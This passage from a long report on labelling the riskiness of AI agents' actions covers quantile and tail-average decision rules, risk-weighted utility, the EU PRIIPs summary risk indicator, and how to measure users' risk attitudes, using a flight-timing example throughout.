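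where τ is the tail level, *Q*τ is the quantile at that level and *u* is the utility function. Any change to *u* that keeps the outcomes in the same order leaves the agent's choices as they were. Expected utility lacks this property, because stretching the gap between two outcomes can change which action has the higher average.

In the flight example, raising the cost of a missed flight from $600 to $6,000 therefore changes no choice at any tail level. Any cost above $100 gives the same choices, because catching the flight after a six-hour wait is still better than missing it after a one-hour wait. A developer who uses tail levels doesn't have to estimate the cost of a missed flight. But the resulting labels, like hand-written ones, don't change for a traveller for whom missing the flight would be worse.

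Using only the order of outcomes is more attractive when they have no meaningful numbers. Suppose people grade each outcome's harm from L1 to L5, as Li and colleagues graded tools, and an action has a 3% chance of an L4 outcome and otherwise leads to an L1 outcome. The action's quantile is L1 at a tail level of 5% and L4 at 1%. The developer gets both results without adding or multiplying ranks, the kind of arithmetic Krisper warned against.

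Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, found five axioms that a person's choices satisfy exactly when the person maximises a quantile. Four of them require the person to rank all the actions consistently, prefer some actions to others, treat likelihoods in a way that fits ordinary probabilities, and meet a technical continuity condition. The remaining axiom, which sets quantile choice apart, requires every action to have a "pivotal" event whose result settles the action's value. Changing the other results doesn't affect that value as long as the worse ones stay no better than the pivotal result and the better ones stay no worse.

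At a tail level of 5%, the pivotal event for the three-hour arrival is catching the flight, which is worth $940. Missing the flight is worth $340, but the choice would be the same if it meant losing $1 million. The certainty equivalent is the value of the pivotal event, so it is always one of the possible results, here $940, while under expected utility it usually lies between them.

Rostek also reports a 2009 result by the economist Christopher Chambers that strongly supports using quantiles. Quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the order of the outcomes and never rank an action below another that is at least as likely to fall short of every target.

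Manski accepts that quantile choice leaves too many ties. If the airline offers free help that cuts the cost of a missed flight from $600 to $300, the 5% quantile for the three-hour arrival is still $940, so the agent has no reason to accept the help. The 5% quantile also can't separate the gambles in either of Allais's pairs, because it is $1 million for both gambles in one pair and nothing for both in the other. Manski proposes breaking ties by comparing the actions at another quantile, then another if necessary.

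The same paper considers an agent that maximises the chance of a result above a fixed critical value, a rule Manski traces at least to Cramér in 1930. With a critical value of $500, the five arrival times score 70%, 92%, 98%, 99.5% and 99.95%, which is the sensible order. But the developer has to choose the critical value carefully. At $900, the six-hour arrival scores 0%, because the traveller ends up with only $880 even after catching the flight.

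### When a lower tail level means more caution

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that in quantile choice, a person's caution depends on the tail level, not on the utility function. A person with a higher level is more willing to take risks.

Two travel options that Clatterbuck and colleagues use to measure a user's caution also illustrate this. The one with a long layover takes 14 hours with 40% probability and 16 hours otherwise. The one with a short layover takes 8 hours with 40% probability and 20 hours otherwise. Both average 15.2 hours. An agent with a tail level of 60% or lower compares 16 hours with 20 and books the long layover. An agent with a higher level compares 14 hours with 8 and books the short layover.

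Manski and Rostek prove that lower levels are always more cautious in this sense, but only for pairs of actions whose distributions cross once. The distributions for the two layovers cross once, because the long layover is better at every quantile up to 60% and worse at every quantile above it. The distributions for any two of the arrival times cross twice. The longer wait is worse at the lowest quantiles, where the traveller misses the flight either way, better in the middle, and worse again at the highest, where she catches it either way. This is why an agent with an extremely low tail level arrives only an hour ahead. Before using tail levels as profiles, a developer should check which action the agent chooses at the lowest one.

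### Whether people choose by quantiles

Banks often watch the 1% or 5% quantile of their returns, and oil companies look at the output that a well has a 90% chance of exceeding. In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 61 students at the University of Arizona to find out whether individuals also choose by quantiles.

Each student first made 242 choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6 or $10, and a riskier one, which paid $2 or $16 in half the choices and $2 or $24 in the other half. The chance of the lower prize in each lottery ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the students saw every combination. Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 should make the riskier lottery more attractive to someone who maximises expected utility, but it should make no difference to someone who maximises a quantile, because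 the order of the prizes stays the same.

The researchers fitted both models to each student's choices and checked which predicted more of them correctly. Depending on a cut-off in the analysis, the quantile model did better for 19 to 25 of the 61 students, and expected utility did better for 35 to 40. On average, the two models' success rates differed by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, so many students may have been matched to one model or the other almost by chance.

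In each of the second part's eight rounds, each student chose one of six rules for a computer program to apply on their behalf. Three of the rules maximised the average of either the money, its square root or its square. The other three, the quantile rules, maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Students chose a quantile rule between 38% and 56% of the time, depending on the round, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked at random.

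The students who chose consistently provide better evidence. Ten chose quantile rules in at least seven of the eight rounds, and twelve chose averages that often. Random choice would produce about two students of each kind. The published version, also called *Do people maximize quantiles?* (2022), reports that the quantile model better describes 32–55% of people, compared with 30–50% in the working paper.

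These results give little support to a 5% rule. About 80% of the students had an estimated tail level between 30% and 60%, and the average was 42%. The most cautious rule on the menu used the 25% quantile. The lottery choices couldn't have revealed a 5% rule anyway, because the probabilities came in steps of ten percentage points, so every tail level up to 10% leads to the same choices. Small gambles also may not show how people choose when something could go badly wrong.

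In a later experiment on investment portfolios, De Castro, Galvao and Kim compared quantile choice with a rule that trades off average return against variance. Quantile choice predicted people's decisions better when the differences between the lotteries were easy to assess, and the mean–variance rule did better when they were hard to assess.

### What a quantile leaves out

A 5% quantile stays the same however bad the worst 5% of results are. Suppose one action has a 4% chance of sending a message to the wrong colleague, and another has a 4% chance of wiping a production database. If the two actions otherwise turn out equally well, they get the same score.

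The driver from the previous section has a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. An agent that ranks the driver's insurance options this way, at a tail level of 5%, would refuse full cover even for $1, although the cover would save $20 on average. At a tail level of 0.1% or lower, the agent would pay up to almost $20,000 for the same cover. Rostek finds similar behaviour in a stylised model of American prescription drug insurance. Even at a fair price, only people who consider only the worst case insure fully, and some people buy no insurance. Expected utility theory predicts that everyone who is averse to risk would buy full cover at that price.

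Ranking actions by a quantile can also penalise spreading risk. Suppose an investor has $100 to lend, and each borrower has an independent 4% chance of repaying nothing. If she lends it all to one borrower, her loss at the 5% quantile is $0. If she lends $50 to each of two borrowers, the chance that at least one repays nothing is 7.8%, so her loss at the 5% quantile is $50. An agent minimising this loss would lend everything to one borrower, even though splitting the money cuts the chance of losing it all from 4% to 0.16%.

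For this sort of reason, Rostek warns against choosing by quantile when the spread of outcomes matters. The effect doesn't occur with every investment. In *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) derive conditions under which investors who maximise a quantile below the median diversify fully, while those who maximise a higher one don't diversify at all. The two loans evidently don't meet those conditions. An agent's actions probably resemble the loans more than a portfolio of shares, since many actions either work or fail completely.

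Rostek notes that people who manage financial risk typically use a quantile to rule out some actions, then choose the one with the highest average from those left. For the flight, a developer could require a 1% quantile of at least $500. Four hours and six hours would pass, and the agent would choose four hours because it has the higher average. This is a sensible use of a quantile because the rest of the distribution still affects the decision. But any action with a failure chance below 1% still passes, however much damage the failure would do.

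### Small risks over many actions

Labels on single actions can hide a large total risk. If the limit is a 5% chance of failure, an action with a 4% chance passes. If an agent takes two such actions and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. With twenty actions it is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. A dangerous job can also pass if the agent divides it into small steps and each step is checked separately.

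A developer can limit this by giving the agent a risk allowance for the whole job. For example, allowing each of twenty actions a 0.25% chance of failure keeps the chance of any failure to at most 5%. This works even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The agent could also divide the allowance unequally, using 4% on one important step and keeping 1% for the rest, and ask the user before going over the limit.

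For a traveller with twenty flights, an allowance of 0.25% per flight means arriving six hours ahead each time. Compared with arriving three hours ahead, she would spend $1,200 more on waiting and save an average of $234 on missed flights. That is a bad bargain, because a missed flight is a nuisance she can pay for and recover from. An allowance for the whole job makes more sense when a single failure would be irreversible, such as losing the only copy of a database.

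If an agent takes an action with a 4% chance of failure once for each of 1,000 users, the developer should expect about 40 failures, even though each user saw a label based on a single action.

Another problem with applying quantile choice to a whole sequence of actions is that the agent may abandon its plan halfway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a storm will slow the traffic before a traveller leaves for the airport. If it does, she has a 30% chance of missing her flight if she takes a free shuttle, but is sure to catch it if she takes a $50 taxi. Without a storm, she is sure to catch it either way. The trip is worth $940 if she takes the shuttle and catches the flight, $890 if she takes the taxi, and $340 if she misses the flight.

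Before she knows about the storm, planning to take the shuttle in a storm gives her a 3% chance of missing the flight, so the 5% quantile is $940. Planning to take the taxi instead gives her a 10% chance of having $890, so the 5% quantile is $890, and she plans on the shuttle. But once the storm arrives, the 5% quantile is $340 for the shuttle and $890 for the taxi, so she switches to the taxi. Someone who maximised expected value would choose the taxi both times.

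In 2019 the economists Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao published a model of quantile choice over time that avoids such reversals. According to *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025), they later gave axioms for quantile choice both at a single time and over time. In their model, a situation's value is the utility of the current step plus the discounted quantile of the value from the next step onwards. The traveller therefore works backwards, sees that she would take the taxi in a storm, and plans on it from the start.

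Taking a quantile at every step removes small risks before they can add up. In a sequence of twenty actions that each have a 4% chance of failure, the 5% quantile at each step is success. The model therefore gives the sequence the value it would have if every action succeeded, although at least one fails 56% of the time. Developers who use this kind of planning need to account for the total risk separately.

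### The tail average

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall, takes account of how bad the worst results are. At 5%, it is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. The traveller who arrives three hours ahead misses 2% of flights, so her worst 5% consists of that 2% and another 3% in which she catches the flight:

(0.02 × $340 + 0.03 × $940) ÷ 0.05 = $700

| Hours ahead | Expected value | 5% quantile | 5% tail average |
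|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $380 | $380 |
| 2 | $912 | $360 | $360 |
| 3 | $928 | $940 | $700 |
| 4 | $917 | $920 | $860 |
| 6 | $879.70 | $880 | $874 |

The tail average ranks six hours first, as a cautious traveller might want, and clearly separates three hours from four. But it ranks two hours below one hour, even though the longer wait cuts the chance of missing the flight from 30% to 8%. Both chances are above 5%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all missed flights in either case, and the tail averages differ only by the $20 that the longer wait adds to the cost of a missed flight.

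With the worst 10% of outcomes instead, two hours correctly ranks above one hour, at $480 against $380. Four hours now comes first at $890, ahead of six hours at $877. If some actions fail often, the developer should therefore use a larger share of outcomes than the usual 5%, although no single share is ideal for both the riskiest and the safest actions.

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues listed four conditions that a good measure of financial risk should meet. If one position always pays at least as much as another, it can't be riskier. Adding a sure sum of money lowers the risk by that sum, and doubling a position doubles its risk. The risk of two positions held together can't be more than the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles can break this last condition. In the example of the two loans, each loan has a loss of $0 at the 5% quantile, but the pair has a loss of $50.

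The tail average meets all four conditions. If the investor lends the whole $100 to one borrower, her average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $80. If she splits it between two, that average loss falls to $51.60, so an agent that minimised it would split the money.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute the tail average without finding the quantile first. For gains, and with the worst 5%, their formula is

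tail average = the largest value, over all targets *t*, of *t* − (average shortfall below *t*) ÷ 0.05

For the three-hour arrival, a target of $940 gives an average shortfall of 0.02 × $600 = $12, and $940 − $12 ÷ 0.05 is again $700. Every other target gives a lower figure. The formula is most useful when an agent has many possible actions, such as all the ways to divide money among hundreds of investments. A computer can then search for the best action and the best target together, often with standard linear programming.

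The tail average, unlike a quantile, depends on how large the possible losses are. At 5%, it multiplies the chance of missing the flight by twenty, capped at 100%. If an employer pays all but $150 of the cost of a missed flight, arriving four hours ahead scores $905 and arriving six hours ahead scores $878.50, so the cautious traveller no longer has a reason to choose six.

However, this responsiveness requires the developer to know how bad the rare outcomes are, while a quantile requires less information. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that a quantile always exists, while an average may not if extreme outcomes are too likely. Suppose an action loses $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible loss adds $1 to the average, so the average loss is infinite, and so is the tail average. The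 loss at the 5% quantile is only $32. But an agent that accepted the action because of that figure would be taking a risk nobody could afford, so the infinite result is arguably more informative.

### Different weights for ranked outcomes

Expected value, quantiles and tail averages are all weighted averages of the outcomes, where an outcome's weight depends on its position in the order from worst to best. Expected value gives each percentage point of probability the same weight. The 5% quantile puts all the weight on the outcome at the 5% point, and the 5% tail average spreads it evenly over the worst 5%.

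*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) studies dual utility theory, a general theory of this kind. In this theory, money keeps its face value, and a person's caution changes the weight of each position.

The philosopher Lara Buchak combined this approach with expected utility theory in risk-weighted expected utility, which she defended at length in a 2013 book. It uses a utility function for the outcomes and a risk function *r* for the probabilities. For an action with two possible results,

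value = *u*(worse result) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better result) − *u*(worse result)]

where *p* is the chance of the better result. The agent starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by *r*(*p*) instead of *p*. If there are more than two results, each step up from the worst one adds its own improvement in the same way, with *p* as the chance of doing at least that well. When utility is simply dollars, suitable choices of *r* also produce the other three rules. For the three-hour arrival, *p* is 98%:

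| Rule | Risk function *r*(*p*) | *r*(0.98) | Value of arriving 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | *p* | 0.98 | $928 |
| 5% quantile | 0 up to 95%, then 1 | 1 | $940 |
| 5% tail average | 0 up to 95%, then a straight line up to 1 | 0.6 | $700 |
| A moderately cautious rule | *p*² | 0.9604 | $916.24 |

The table helps explain the trouble with two hours. The chance of catching the flight is 70% for one hour and 92% for two. Both the quantile and the tail average have an *r* of 0 for everything up to 95%, so the improvement from 70% to 92% adds nothing to either score. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it adds a lot, and two hours scores $868 compared with $674 for one hour. The difference between the expected value and this score falls steadily from $126 for one hour to 30 cents for six, so it could serve as a risk score for all five actions.

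Squaring gives the average result the traveller would get if she took the trip twice and kept only the worse result. An exponent of 3 corresponds to the worst of three trips, and so on. A developer could use the exponent as a risk profile, since exponents of 0.1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 20 make the agent choose to arrive one, two, three, four and six hours ahead, respectively. At exponents above about 3,580, the agent would go back to arriving one hour ahead, as it does with very low tail levels.

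Risk weighting can also account for Allais's pairs of gambles, which values alone could not do. With an exponent of 3 and utility in dollars, the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth about $974,000, less than the certain $1 million. In the other pair, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth $5,000 and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth $1,331. The agent therefore makes the choice most people make in both pairs.

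The developer still has to justify the risk function. Few people could say whether their exponent is 2 or 3, and the choice between three and four hours depends on it. A tail level is easier to explain, because a user can at least understand "plan for the worst day in twenty".

### Forecasts and learned agents

An agent rarely has the whole outcome distribution. It may have only a prediction set, which is a list or range of possibilities that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. In 2025 Shayan Kiyani and colleagues showed that an agent that wants the best possible quantile can find each action's worst case in the set and choose the action whose worst case is best. They also worked out which prediction set the forecaster should supply, and gave a method for building one from any predictive model with guaranteed coverage.

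For the flight, the forecast could cover how long the traveller needs to reach the gate. The set "up to three hours" contains the true time on 98% of days, more than the required 95%. If the true time is in that set, she is certain to catch the flight by arriving three, four or six hours ahead, so she arrives three hours ahead and gets $940. This is also the choice with the highest 5% quantile. A 99% set would have to extend to four hours, and she would then arrive four hours ahead.

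The choice of set matters as much as its coverage. A forecaster could also reach 95% by leaving out the fastest 5% of days and keeping all the slowest ones. On the slowest days the traveller misses the flight even if she arrives six hours ahead, so arriving one hour ahead has the best worst outcome because it saves her time. Both sets have 95% coverage, but only "up to three hours" is useful to her.

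Agents that learn by trial and error can also use the tail. In 2018, Will Dabney and colleagues described a neural network that predicts an action's result at any chosen quantile. The agent normally averages these predictions over all quantiles and takes the action with the highest average. If it averages only over quantiles up to 10%, it chooses by the tail average instead.

Learning only from the worst outcomes is slow, however, because an agent that updates on its worst 5% of trials discards the other 95%. In 2022 Ido Greenberg and colleagues described another problem, which they called "blindness to success". Suppose an agent usually arrives at the airport one hour before its flight, but occasionally arrives six hours before and catches it. In its worst 5% of trials, it always arrived one hour ahead and missed the flight. These trials are equally bad, so the agent can't learn anything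 by comparing them, and it discards the successful trials from which it could have learned to arrive earlier. Greenberg and colleagues got better results by training the agent on all its trials at first, then gradually narrowing to the worst ones.

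## Turning scores into labels and matching them to a user

A developer who has scored every action still has to turn the scores into labels and decide which labels suit which user. For the flight, even the order of the actions depends on the method. This table ranks the arrival times, in hours ahead, from safest to riskiest:

| Method | Safest | Second | Third | Fourth | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
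| Expert table | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Relative risk premium (*r* = 2) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% quantile | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% tail average | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

### When the methods disagree

Averaging the four ranks gives a bad answer here. One hour and two hours both have an average rank of 4.5, so they tie, although the traveller misses 30% of flights with one hour and 8% with two. The average counts the quantile and the tail average separately, although both go wrong because they depend only on the worst 5% of outcomes.

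It is better to find out why the methods disagree. A score based on the worst 5% doesn't change when the chance of failure falls from 30% to 8%, so the developer should disregard it for that pair. The 5% quantile ranks three hours ahead of six only because it leaves out failures that are less than 5% likely. A developer who cares about those failures should disregard it there too.

Reasonable evaluators will still disagree about some actions, as they did about the gamble with a rare result of 10. When they do, the developer could use the riskier of the two labels until a person has reviewed the action.

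### Where to put the cut points

The simplest way to turn a ranking into labels is to assign them by position, so that the safest of five actions is labelled "extremely safe" and the riskiest "extremely risky". But an agent choosing between five fonts for a letter would then have to label one of them "extremely risky", even though all five are harmless. If all five actions could wipe a database, one would still be labelled "extremely safe".

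Fixed thresholds avoid this. With cut points at relative risk premiums of 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10%, the five arrival times get five different labels. These cut points are invented to fit the example, so the neat result is no evidence that they are right. They are more informative when applied to a different airport. Suppose that at a small airport the traveller is only a tenth as likely to miss the flight at each arrival time, and everything else stays the same:

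| Hours ahead | Premium, original airport | Label | Premium, small airport | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | Extremely risky | 2.7% | Moderate |
| 2 | 7.1% | Risky | 0.8% | Safe |
| 3 | 2.2% | Moderate | 0.2% | Safe |
| 4 | 0.6% | Safe | 0.06% | Extremely safe |
| 6 | 0.07% | Extremely safe | 0.007% | Extremely safe |

Labels based on rank would be the same at both airports. With fixed thresholds, no action at the small airport is labelled risky, and a user can compare labels between the two airports. But some classes may be empty while others contain many actions.

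### Thresholds based on costs

Clatterbuck and colleagues do not suggest any cut points. One way to justify a cut point is to tie it to a change in what the agent does, such as asking the user before it acts. Asking takes the user's time and attention, so it makes sense only if the expected harm outweighs that burden.

Suppose a question costs the traveller $5. The expected harm from a missed flight is its probability times $600, or $180, $48, $12, $3 and $0.30 for the five arrival times. The agent would ask before planning on one, two or three hours, and go ahead without asking for four or six. If missing the flight cost her $6,000, the expected harm for four hours would be $30, and the agent would ask about that too. A cautious user might also want the agent to add her risk premium to the expected harm. With the original $600 loss and the evaluator whose *r* is 2, the premium for four hours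 is $5.55. The total is then $8.55, so the agent would ask.

However, a question helps only if the answer changes what the agent does. If the agent asks about three hours and the traveller switches to four, she lowers her expected harm by $9 but spends another $20 on waiting. The expected harm is therefore the most that a question can save. A more exact rule is to ask when

chance of harm × size of harm × chance that asking prevents it > cost of asking

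If a deletion has a 1% chance of destroying $2,000 worth of work, the expected harm is $20. If asking the user to approve it costs her 50 cents' worth of time, the question is worth asking if she would catch more than one mistake in 40. A user who gets dozens of questions a day may start approving them without reading, so setting the risk threshold for asking too low can make even the important questions less likely to prevent harm.

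### Matching and capping

Once the actions have labels, an agent can use them in two ways. With matching, which is how Clatterbuck and colleagues use them, each user gets the action whose label corresponds to her own class. With a cap, the agent considers every action up to the user's limit and takes the one with the highest expected value. For the original airport, the results are:

| User's class | Hours ahead with matching | Expected value | Hours ahead with a cap | Expected value |
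|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk aversion | 6 | $879.70 | 6 | $879.70 |
| Additional risk aversion | 4 | $917 | 4 | $917 |
| Default | 3 | $928 | 3 | $928 |
| Additional risk love | 2 | $912 | 3 | $928 |
| Extreme risk love | 1 | $800 | 3 | $928 |

With a cap, no traveller arrives one or two hours ahead, because three hours is both safer and better on average. Matching costs the boldest traveller $128 on average. In return, if she catches the flight, her outcome is worth $980 after a one-hour wait instead of $940 after a three-hour wait.

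Few people would want that trade. With the utility function used for the premiums, a traveller prefers two hours to three only if her *r* is below about −1.8. In Holt and Laury's experiment, someone with an *r* that low would choose a 10% chance of $3.85 and a 90% chance of 10 cents over a lottery that pays at least $1.60.

Yet many people arrive only an hour or two before a flight. A more likely explanation is that their time is worth more than $20 an hour. The third hour saves the traveller $36 in expected harm, so arriving two hours ahead is best on average if an hour costs her $50, and one hour ahead is best if it costs $150. Even a cautious traveller can have good reason to arrive later. At $100 an hour, the evaluator with an *r* of 2 has a higher certainty equivalent for two hours ($645) than for three ($625).

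Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent should watch what the user does and move her to a different profile if her behaviour clashes with her answer to the risk question. But the agent could easily misread her behaviour. If a cautious but busy lawyer arrived late for every flight, the agent might conclude that she liked risk. To avoid this, it should learn what her time is worth before it draws conclusions about her attitude to risk. The proposal would at least limit the harm from such a mistake, because Clatterbuck and colleagues don't want the agent to use what it learns about flights in decisions about investments or health.

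A cap also works better when some classes are empty. At the small airport, no action is labelled "risky" or "extremely risky", so matching finds no action for the two boldest classes of user. With a cap, the agent sends them one hour ahead, as it does the default traveller, because that action has the highest average, $962. A cap fails only when every action is above the user's limit, and then the agent has to ask her or decline.

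Under a cap, the agent ignores risk below the limit, so it will choose the riskiest permitted action if that action offers one more dollar of expected value. A developer could reduce this problem by having the agent maximise the certainty equivalent instead, but would then have to choose an evaluator for each class.

### The European risk indicator

Many buyers of investment products in the European Union already see risk labels. Sellers of packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs) must give buyers a short key information document that includes a summary risk indicator from 1 to 7. The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's legal database, sets out how to compute the indicator.

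The calculation starts with the 2.5% quantile of the investor's return over the recommended holding period. For an ordinary fund, the formula is

VaR = σ√*N* × (−1.96 + 0.474*S* ÷ √*N* − 0.0687*K* ÷ *N* + 0.146*S*² ÷ *N*) − 0.5σ²*N*

Here VaR stands for value at risk. σ is the standard deviation of the returns in one trading period, *N* is the number of trading periods in the holding period, *S* is the skew of the returns, and *K* is their excess kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur. The −1.96 is the 2.5% quantile of a standard bell curve, and the terms after it correct for returns that don't follow one. The seller then converts the result into an equivalent annual volatility, where *T* is the holding period in years:

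equivalent volatility = (√(3.842 − 2 × VaR) − 1.96) ÷ √*T*

Suppose a fund's returns follow a bell curve with a volatility of 15% a year, and the holding period is five years. The VaR is −0.714 on a logarithmic scale, which means a 2.5% chance that the investor ends up with 49% or less of her money. The second formula turns this back into a volatility of 15%. The fund then gets its market risk class from fixed thresholds:

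| Class | Equivalent volatility | Description shown to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.5% | The lowest |
| 2 | 0.5% to 5% | Low |
| 3 | 5% to 12% | Medium-low |
| 4 | 12% to 20% | Medium |
| 5 | 20% to 30% | Medium-high |
| 6 | 30% to 80% | The second-highest |
| 7 | Above 80% | The highest |

The descriptions come from the original text by the European Commission (2017).

The regulation requires cautious labels where data is poor or losses have no limit. A product on which investors can lose more than they put in automatically goes into class 7. A product priced less often than once a month, with no suitable substitute for those prices, goes into class 6. If prices are monthly, the seller can calculate the class but has to add one to the result. A developer could also give cautious labels to actions with few records.

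The seller also rates credit risk, the chance that whoever owes the investor money can't pay, from 1 to 6. A table combines this rating with the market class. A credit rating of 1 or 2 leaves the market class unchanged, while a 3 sets a minimum final class of 3, a 4 or 5 sets a minimum of 5, and a 6 sets a minimum of 6. A product with low market risk therefore can't get a low label if the company behind it has poor credit. The table doesn't add or multiply ranks, so it also avoids the arithmetic that causes trouble in risk matrices.

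The thresholds are still in force, unchanged in the version that has applied since March 2023 (Better Regulation's *Annex II Methodology for the presentation of risk*, 2023). The United Kingdom has revoked its own copy of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017). On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament approved a reform of the EU document by 311 votes to 261, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). The reform, which the Council still has to adopt, keeps the indicator and puts it in a new summary panel. Most of the changes are expected to take effect in mid-2029, according to William Fry's *Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment* (2026).

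### What the classes tell buyers

*Migration to the PRIIPs framework* (Herr, Clausse and Vrins, 2021) uses 200 randomly chosen funds to compare this method with an older seven-class scale for European investment funds, which used the plain standard deviation. Replacing the standard deviation with the tail-based measure, and changing nothing else, moved at most 6.5% of the funds to a different class in any year from 2017 to 2021.

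The effect is small because the formula divides the corrections for skew and extreme returns by √*N* or *N*, so they shrink over a long holding period. If the fund with 15% volatility has the average skew and kurtosis that Herr and colleagues found in 2020, its equivalent volatility, calculated from weekly data, rises only to 15.5%.

The new cut points mattered much more. A fund with a volatility of 25% moved from class 7 to class 5. Under the new method, three classes held about 90% of the funds, and no fund was in class 7. Among funds that invest in shares, 77% were in class 4, so a buyer choosing between two of them would usually see the same number on both. The regulator made the classes wide to leave room for much riskier products. A developer who uses one scale for everything from fonts to databases will face the same problem.

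Using two years of daily prices instead of five, as the regulation allows for newer funds, also changed the class of 19.5% to 37.5% of the funds, depending on the year. A fund that opened just after a crisis can therefore look safer than an older fund with the same risk. Similarly, a new tool could look safer than it is if nothing has gone wrong yet in the agent's logs. Adding a class for poor data, however, can overstate risk. Herr and colleagues estimate that the extra class for monthly prices does so for about 88% of funds, compared with what daily prices would show.

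These results suggest that a developer should worry more about cut points and data than about the exact tail formula. That advice suits investment funds better than an agent's actions, because fund returns mostly vary by degree, while an agent's actions may almost always work and occasionally fail completely. The choice of score did change the order in the flight example.

There is little evidence on whether the classes help buyers. The European supervisory authorities considered consumer test findings when they drafted changes to the key information document (*Annex to Letter ESA 2020 19*, 2020), but testing a document does not show that its risk number leads to better choices. Herr and colleagues studied funds, not buyers, though they warn that investors may mistake a change in method for a change in risk, and sell. They also note that such indicators have critics, including an American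 fund industry body.

Alongside the number, the document must warn about risks that the indicator leaves out, such as exchange rates, and about products that are hard to sell early. The 2017 text also required sellers to show what the investor might get back in unfavourable, moderate and favourable conditions. An agent could similarly show "4% chance of losing the file" beside the word "risky".

### What users' answers are worth

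Matching and capping both need a measure of the user's attitude to risk. The 0-to-10 question is quick and easy to understand, but it covers risk in general, and people's attitudes differ from one part of life to another. In an early version of their study, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, Dohmen and colleagues also asked about careers, sport, driving, health and money. Answers for different areas had correlations of about 0.5. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about 44% of the most cautious fifth of people in one area are also in the most cautious fifth in another, compared with 20% if there were no correlation.

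Dohmen and colleagues also found that a single component accounted for about 60% of the variation between people, which fits the idea of one underlying willingness to take risks. But this adds little to what the correlations already show, because if five answers all correlate at 0.5 with each other, the largest component always accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%, of the variation.

The rest of the variation may arise because people have different attitudes to risk in different areas, or because they answer inconsistently. Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, measured inconsistency in 16 datasets where people did the same task twice in one session. The tasks were four kinds of choice between gambles for real money, including Holt and Laury's list. In all four, about half of the variation in the results was noise.

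Perez and colleagues didn't test the 0-to-10 question, so it could be more or less noisy. If it were equally noisy, the highest observable correlation between two areas would be 0.5, even if each person had exactly the same attitude in both. The developer would also have to correct extreme answers, because when half the variation is noise, the best estimate of a person's attitude is halfway between her answer and the average. If the average is 5, someone who answers 1 has an estimated attitude of 3, which moves her from "extreme" to "additional" risk aversion. Asking the same people twice would show how large this correction should be.

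Even a perfectly consistent answer would not show which actions suit the user, because nothing in the question connects a 3 to a premium of 1% or a four-hour wait. In a more concrete question, which Clatterbuck and colleagues also take from Dohmen and colleagues, people imagine winning €100,000 and choose how much of it to invest, in steps of €20,000, in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in two years. An evaluator with an *r* of 2 and no other wealth would invest €20,000, so a user's answer can at least help to choose the evaluator.

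Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on such hypothetical choices, because different ways of asking can rank the same people differently by how cautious they are. They prefer to start with the broad question and correct the answer with simple feedback, such as asking whether a layover was too long, too short or about right. This seems sensible for flights, where mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to learn from, but it doesn't help with an action that the user will take only once.

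### Who should set the limits

Even if a developer could measure a user's attitude to risk perfectly, the agent might not be right to copy it. The argument for copying it is that the agent acts for the user, who usually bears the consequences and is entitled to decide how much they matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that users may trust an agent more if it takes the same risks they would. Copying also makes the user more responsible for what happens, which a developer may welcome.

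Copying a user's attitude to risk requires deciding whether to follow what she says or what she does. These can differ, because people often choose more cautiously with real money than they expect to. Clatterbuck and colleagues also acknowledge that some users might be happiest with an agent whose attitude differs from their own.

One argument for limits set by the developer is that an agent that copied a reckless user's attitude to risk could harm other people and expose the developer to legal claims and moral blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues also note that clients don't normally expect a human adviser to share their attitude to risk. Clients rely on openness and on clear rules about who is responsible for what. Noise in the measurements is another reason for limits.

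Clatterbuck and colleagues favour limits. The main danger is that a developer who fears lawsuits will set the limits to protect itself. A needless six-hour wait costs the traveller an average of $48.30 compared with a three-hour wait, but costs the developer nothing.

How much a user's tolerance for risk should count depends on who would suffer if the action failed. A traveller who misses her own flight bears nearly all the consequences, so there is little reason to overrule her. But her willingness to take risks is hardly relevant when her agent could delete her employer's database. Caps make it easy to respect both her limits and those set by others, because the agent can apply whichever is lower. For example, she could allow "risky" actions everywhere, while the developer or her employer allowed only "safe" ones on the database.

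## Testing the labels and finding where they fail

### Consistency

The first test needs no outcome data, so a developer can run it before the agent takes any action. The developer describes each action in several equivalent ways and checks that its label stays the same. For example, "arrive three hours before departure" and "arrive 180 minutes before departure" should get the same label. The developer then changes an argument to make the action more dangerous and checks that the label rises. Permanently deleting a file should be labelled riskier than moving it to a bin where the user can restore it.

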